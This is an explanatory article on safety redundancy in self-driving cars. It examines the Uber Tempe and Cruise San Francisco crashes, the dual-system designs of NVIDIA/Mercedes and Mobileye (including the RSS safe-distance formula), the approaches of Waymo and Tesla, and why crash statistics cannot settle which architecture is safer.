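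After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's emergency braking by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking could then stay on during automated driving.

Uber also redesigned its system. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake even when that could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact, preventing the collision.

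The redesigned core would have responded earlier and more gently than Volvo's add-on. But Uber designed these changes after learning exactly what had gone wrong. Volvo's braking did not depend on anyone finding the fault in Uber's predictions, so it might also have covered undiscovered faults.

Uber resumed testing at a maximum of 25 mph, down from 45. With braking at 7 m/s², this reduces the stopping distance from about 29 m to 9 m. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but an unnecessary stop is less dangerous at 25 mph than at 45.

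The original concern about false alarms was reasonable. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covered 1,194 driving systems, and the recall database entry *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) explains that the software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

The San Francisco accident began when a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table shows Exponent's timeline.

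| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car begins to brake |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 s after | The car stops, then starts to pull forward, reaching 7.7 mph |
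| 5.8 s after | A mismatch in the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car stops again, having dragged her about 20 feet |

To avoid her completely, the car would have had to request braking by the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

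After a collision, Cruise's software chose between keeping the car still and pulling it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, how severe the collision seemed, and whether the impact was on the front or side. In the collision that led to the recall, the software wrongly identified a side impact and pulled the car over instead of keeping it still.

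This happened because the pedestrian's tracked position differed from her real one, so the software calculated the wrong point of impact. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. Waymo (2020) described comparing its maps with live sensor data, which can reveal some such errors if the sensors measure the relevant feature correctly.

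Pulling over is often sensible, because other vehicles can hit a car that stops in a traffic lane. But it moves the car again, which is only safe if the space around and under the car is clear. Cruise's software relied on information that had become unreliable during the collision. The same tracking error led the software to choose pulling over and prevented it from detecting why that was dangerous.

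A rough calculation shows why the car should have stayed still. Suppose stopping in the lane leads to a serious second crash once in 1,000 cases, and pulling over seriously injures anyone under the car. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance of someone being underneath is below 1 in 1,000. An estimate that low is not justified when the car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her.

The car had already been moving for several seconds when a wheel-speed check stopped it. The left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. The check was not designed to detect people, but it succeeded where the collision software had failed because it used a different physical signal.

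### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to update their collision-detection software. According to Cruise, a car with the new version would have stayed still after the October collision. The company installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming driverless operation.

The recall corrected the choice of fallback but not the driving system's failure to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian and throw her into the next lane. Exponent listed that failure as a contributing factor in the first impact. Prioritising the fallback was reasonable, because the dragging was preventable and the first impact was hard to avoid.

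Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 5 to 39 percent, so a company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. Engineers would have had to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating people lying in different positions around the car after a collision.

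Part of the evidence about the accident is not public. Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, including much of its account of the software. Smith (2024) also points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The explanation in Cruise's own summary matches Exponent's but is not independent confirmation.

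Cruise's behaviour afterwards made the consequences worse. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day, but the company relied on a video to disclose it and did not mention it aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Koopman (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24 percent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

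### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz are putting two driving systems in the same car. A learned system, trained end to end to turn sensor data into driving decisions, does most of the driving. A classical system with separate programmed stages runs alongside it. NVIDIA says the classical system provides redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits.

The companies chose the Mercedes CLA for the first version in the United States. This version is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. They also plan a level 4 version of the larger S-Class, designed to drive itself within set conditions without a person ready to take over. Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the S-Class will combine both driving systems with backup computers, cameras, radar and lidar. NVIDIA plans to offer rides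 in it through Uber's network.

NVIDIA argues that copies of one program can share the same mistake, while a learned program and a classical one are likely to fail in different ways. This is plausible for mistakes in planning, but it is less convincing for mistakes in perception unless the two systems also interpret the sensor data separately.

The two systems will sometimes disagree, so the car needs an arbitration rule to choose between them. It can't just average their commands. If a van blocks the lane, one system might steer left around it and the other right, and the average would take the car straight into the van.

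Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has described an evaluator that leaves the learned system in charge when it is confident and otherwise falls back on the classical one. NVIDIA and Soares do not give the rule in their announcements, and several details matter:

- **Confidence.** A learned system can be confident and wrong. The evaluator therefore needs evidence beyond the system's own confidence.
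- **Timing.** Switching during a lane change could leave the classical system in a position from which it has no safe plan.
- **Shared information.** If both systems use the same list of detected objects, neither will respond to a pedestrian missing from the list.
- **Return of control.** The rule has to prevent rapid switching when the situation is close to the threshold.

Uber's car had a simple version of this problem. Two systems could command the brakes and there was no rule for choosing between them, so Uber disabled one. Until NVIDIA and Mercedes publish their rule for choosing between systems and their test results, outsiders can't judge how much protection the classical system adds.

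### Mobileye's guardian and its rules for safe distance

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, separates the sensors as well as the software. One subsystem builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras alone, and another builds its own from radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that two moderately reliable subsystems can together achieve a very low failure rate, and that validating each one takes much less driving data than validating a single, nearly perfect system. The argument depends on the two subsystems rarely failing together, but both could detect a person correctly and still misjudge what that person is about to do.

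Mobileye has also published a method of arbitration. Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems may propose three different paths, none of which has a majority. Mobileye instead assigns different roles to the three systems:

1. The primary system proposes a path.
2. The guardian judges whether that path is safe.
3. If the guardian accepts the path, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the path proposed by the fallback system.

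The car can follow a dangerous path only if at least two systems fail. Either the primary proposes a dangerous path and the guardian accepts it, or the guardian rejects the primary's path and the fallback's path is dangerous. In the second case, either the primary's path was also dangerous or the guardian raised a false alarm.

The Cruise accident shows that this guarantee is weakest when the guardian and the main controller share the same perception data. A guardian using the controller's mistaken track of the pedestrian would have allowed the pullover, so one perception error would have caused both systems to fail. The guardian would have needed separate evidence, such as the wheel speeds or a sensor under the car.

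Mobileye defines safe driving with a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which it published in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the leading car suddenly brakes at c, the hardest braking expected. The following car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder.

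With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 m. If a wet road reduces b to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 59 m. The rule therefore depends on a correct estimate of grip, as the braking filter did. The car also can't apply the right rule to a pedestrian it has misclassified as a vehicle.

### Waymo's check and Tesla's single driver

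Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses a large learned model to generate possible paths, which a separate layer in the car checks before the car follows one. The model also produces an explicit description of the road and the objects on it, which the checking layer can use to assess the paths. Waymo argues that a learned driver should be built for such checking from the start. The design resembles a safety filter, but Waymo has not published enough about the check for outsiders to tell which errors it would catch or how often it intervenes.

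Tesla has concentrated on improving a single learned driving system, which relies on cameras and is trained on driving data from a very large fleet. Tesla argues that separate stages for perception and planning discard useful information, and that no set of written rules can cover every situation. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued that adding lidar and radar can reduce safety, because the system must choose which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

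Uber's experience supports part of this argument. Its radars conflicted with Volvo's, and its perception system passed unstable classifications to its prediction system, which contributed directly to the crash. Relying on one type of sensor avoids disagreement between types, but the readings can still be wrong, as the MCAS accidents showed.

Tesla's approach has an advantage when developers find a fault that retraining can correct, because the retrained system can then handle the situation smoothly without waiting for a safeguard to intervene. Its weakness is that the fault remains until someone finds it. In the cars it sells, Tesla relies on a supervising driver in the meantime, who is as prone to inattention as Uber's operator. A driverless car has no supervising driver, so it needs some other protection.

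### Why crash records do not settle the dispute

Crash report totals are weak evidence about which architecture is safer. The California DMV had received 915 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles by 9 January 2026. Companies testing such vehicles must report every collision that causes damage, injury or death, whoever was at fault. The total is not adjusted for miles driven, so a company with more cars on busy streets can file more reports even if its cars are safer.

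A crash report can also describe a safeguard working correctly. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from Los Angeles in November 2025, in which a cyclist crossed against a red light and a Waymo car stopped to avoid a collision. The reported collision involved a car that had been travelling behind the Waymo. Counting this only as a Waymo crash would hide that the braking may have protected the cyclist.

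Investigations by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA usually begin with a pattern of behaviour rather than a comparison of designs. NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation after two crash reports and two public reports about pedestrians. In October 2025, it opened investigations into traffic violations by Tesla's driver-assistance system and into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. These cases show that systems with very different designs can break traffic rules, but they do not show how often each would have done so with another design.

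The companies also differ in almost everything else that affects safety, including sensors, maps, training data, speed limits and weather. A supervised Tesla or Mercedes has a driver who may prevent a crash, while an empty Waymo does not. If one company has fewer crashes per mile, its architecture is only one of many possible explanations.

Even a fair comparison would need a lot of driving. Suppose one design has a serious crash once every 10 million miles and another has one half as often. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, cars of each design would have to drive about 470 million miles under the same conditions, with no major software changes.

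A company could isolate the effect of its safeguard more directly by running the same learned driver through the same recorded or simulated situations with the safeguard on and off. It could then publish how many collisions the safeguard prevented, how many it caused and how often it intervened unnecessarily. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash did part of this for one event. To cover accidents like the one in San Francisco, the comparison would have to continue after the first impact and include the car's perception errors.
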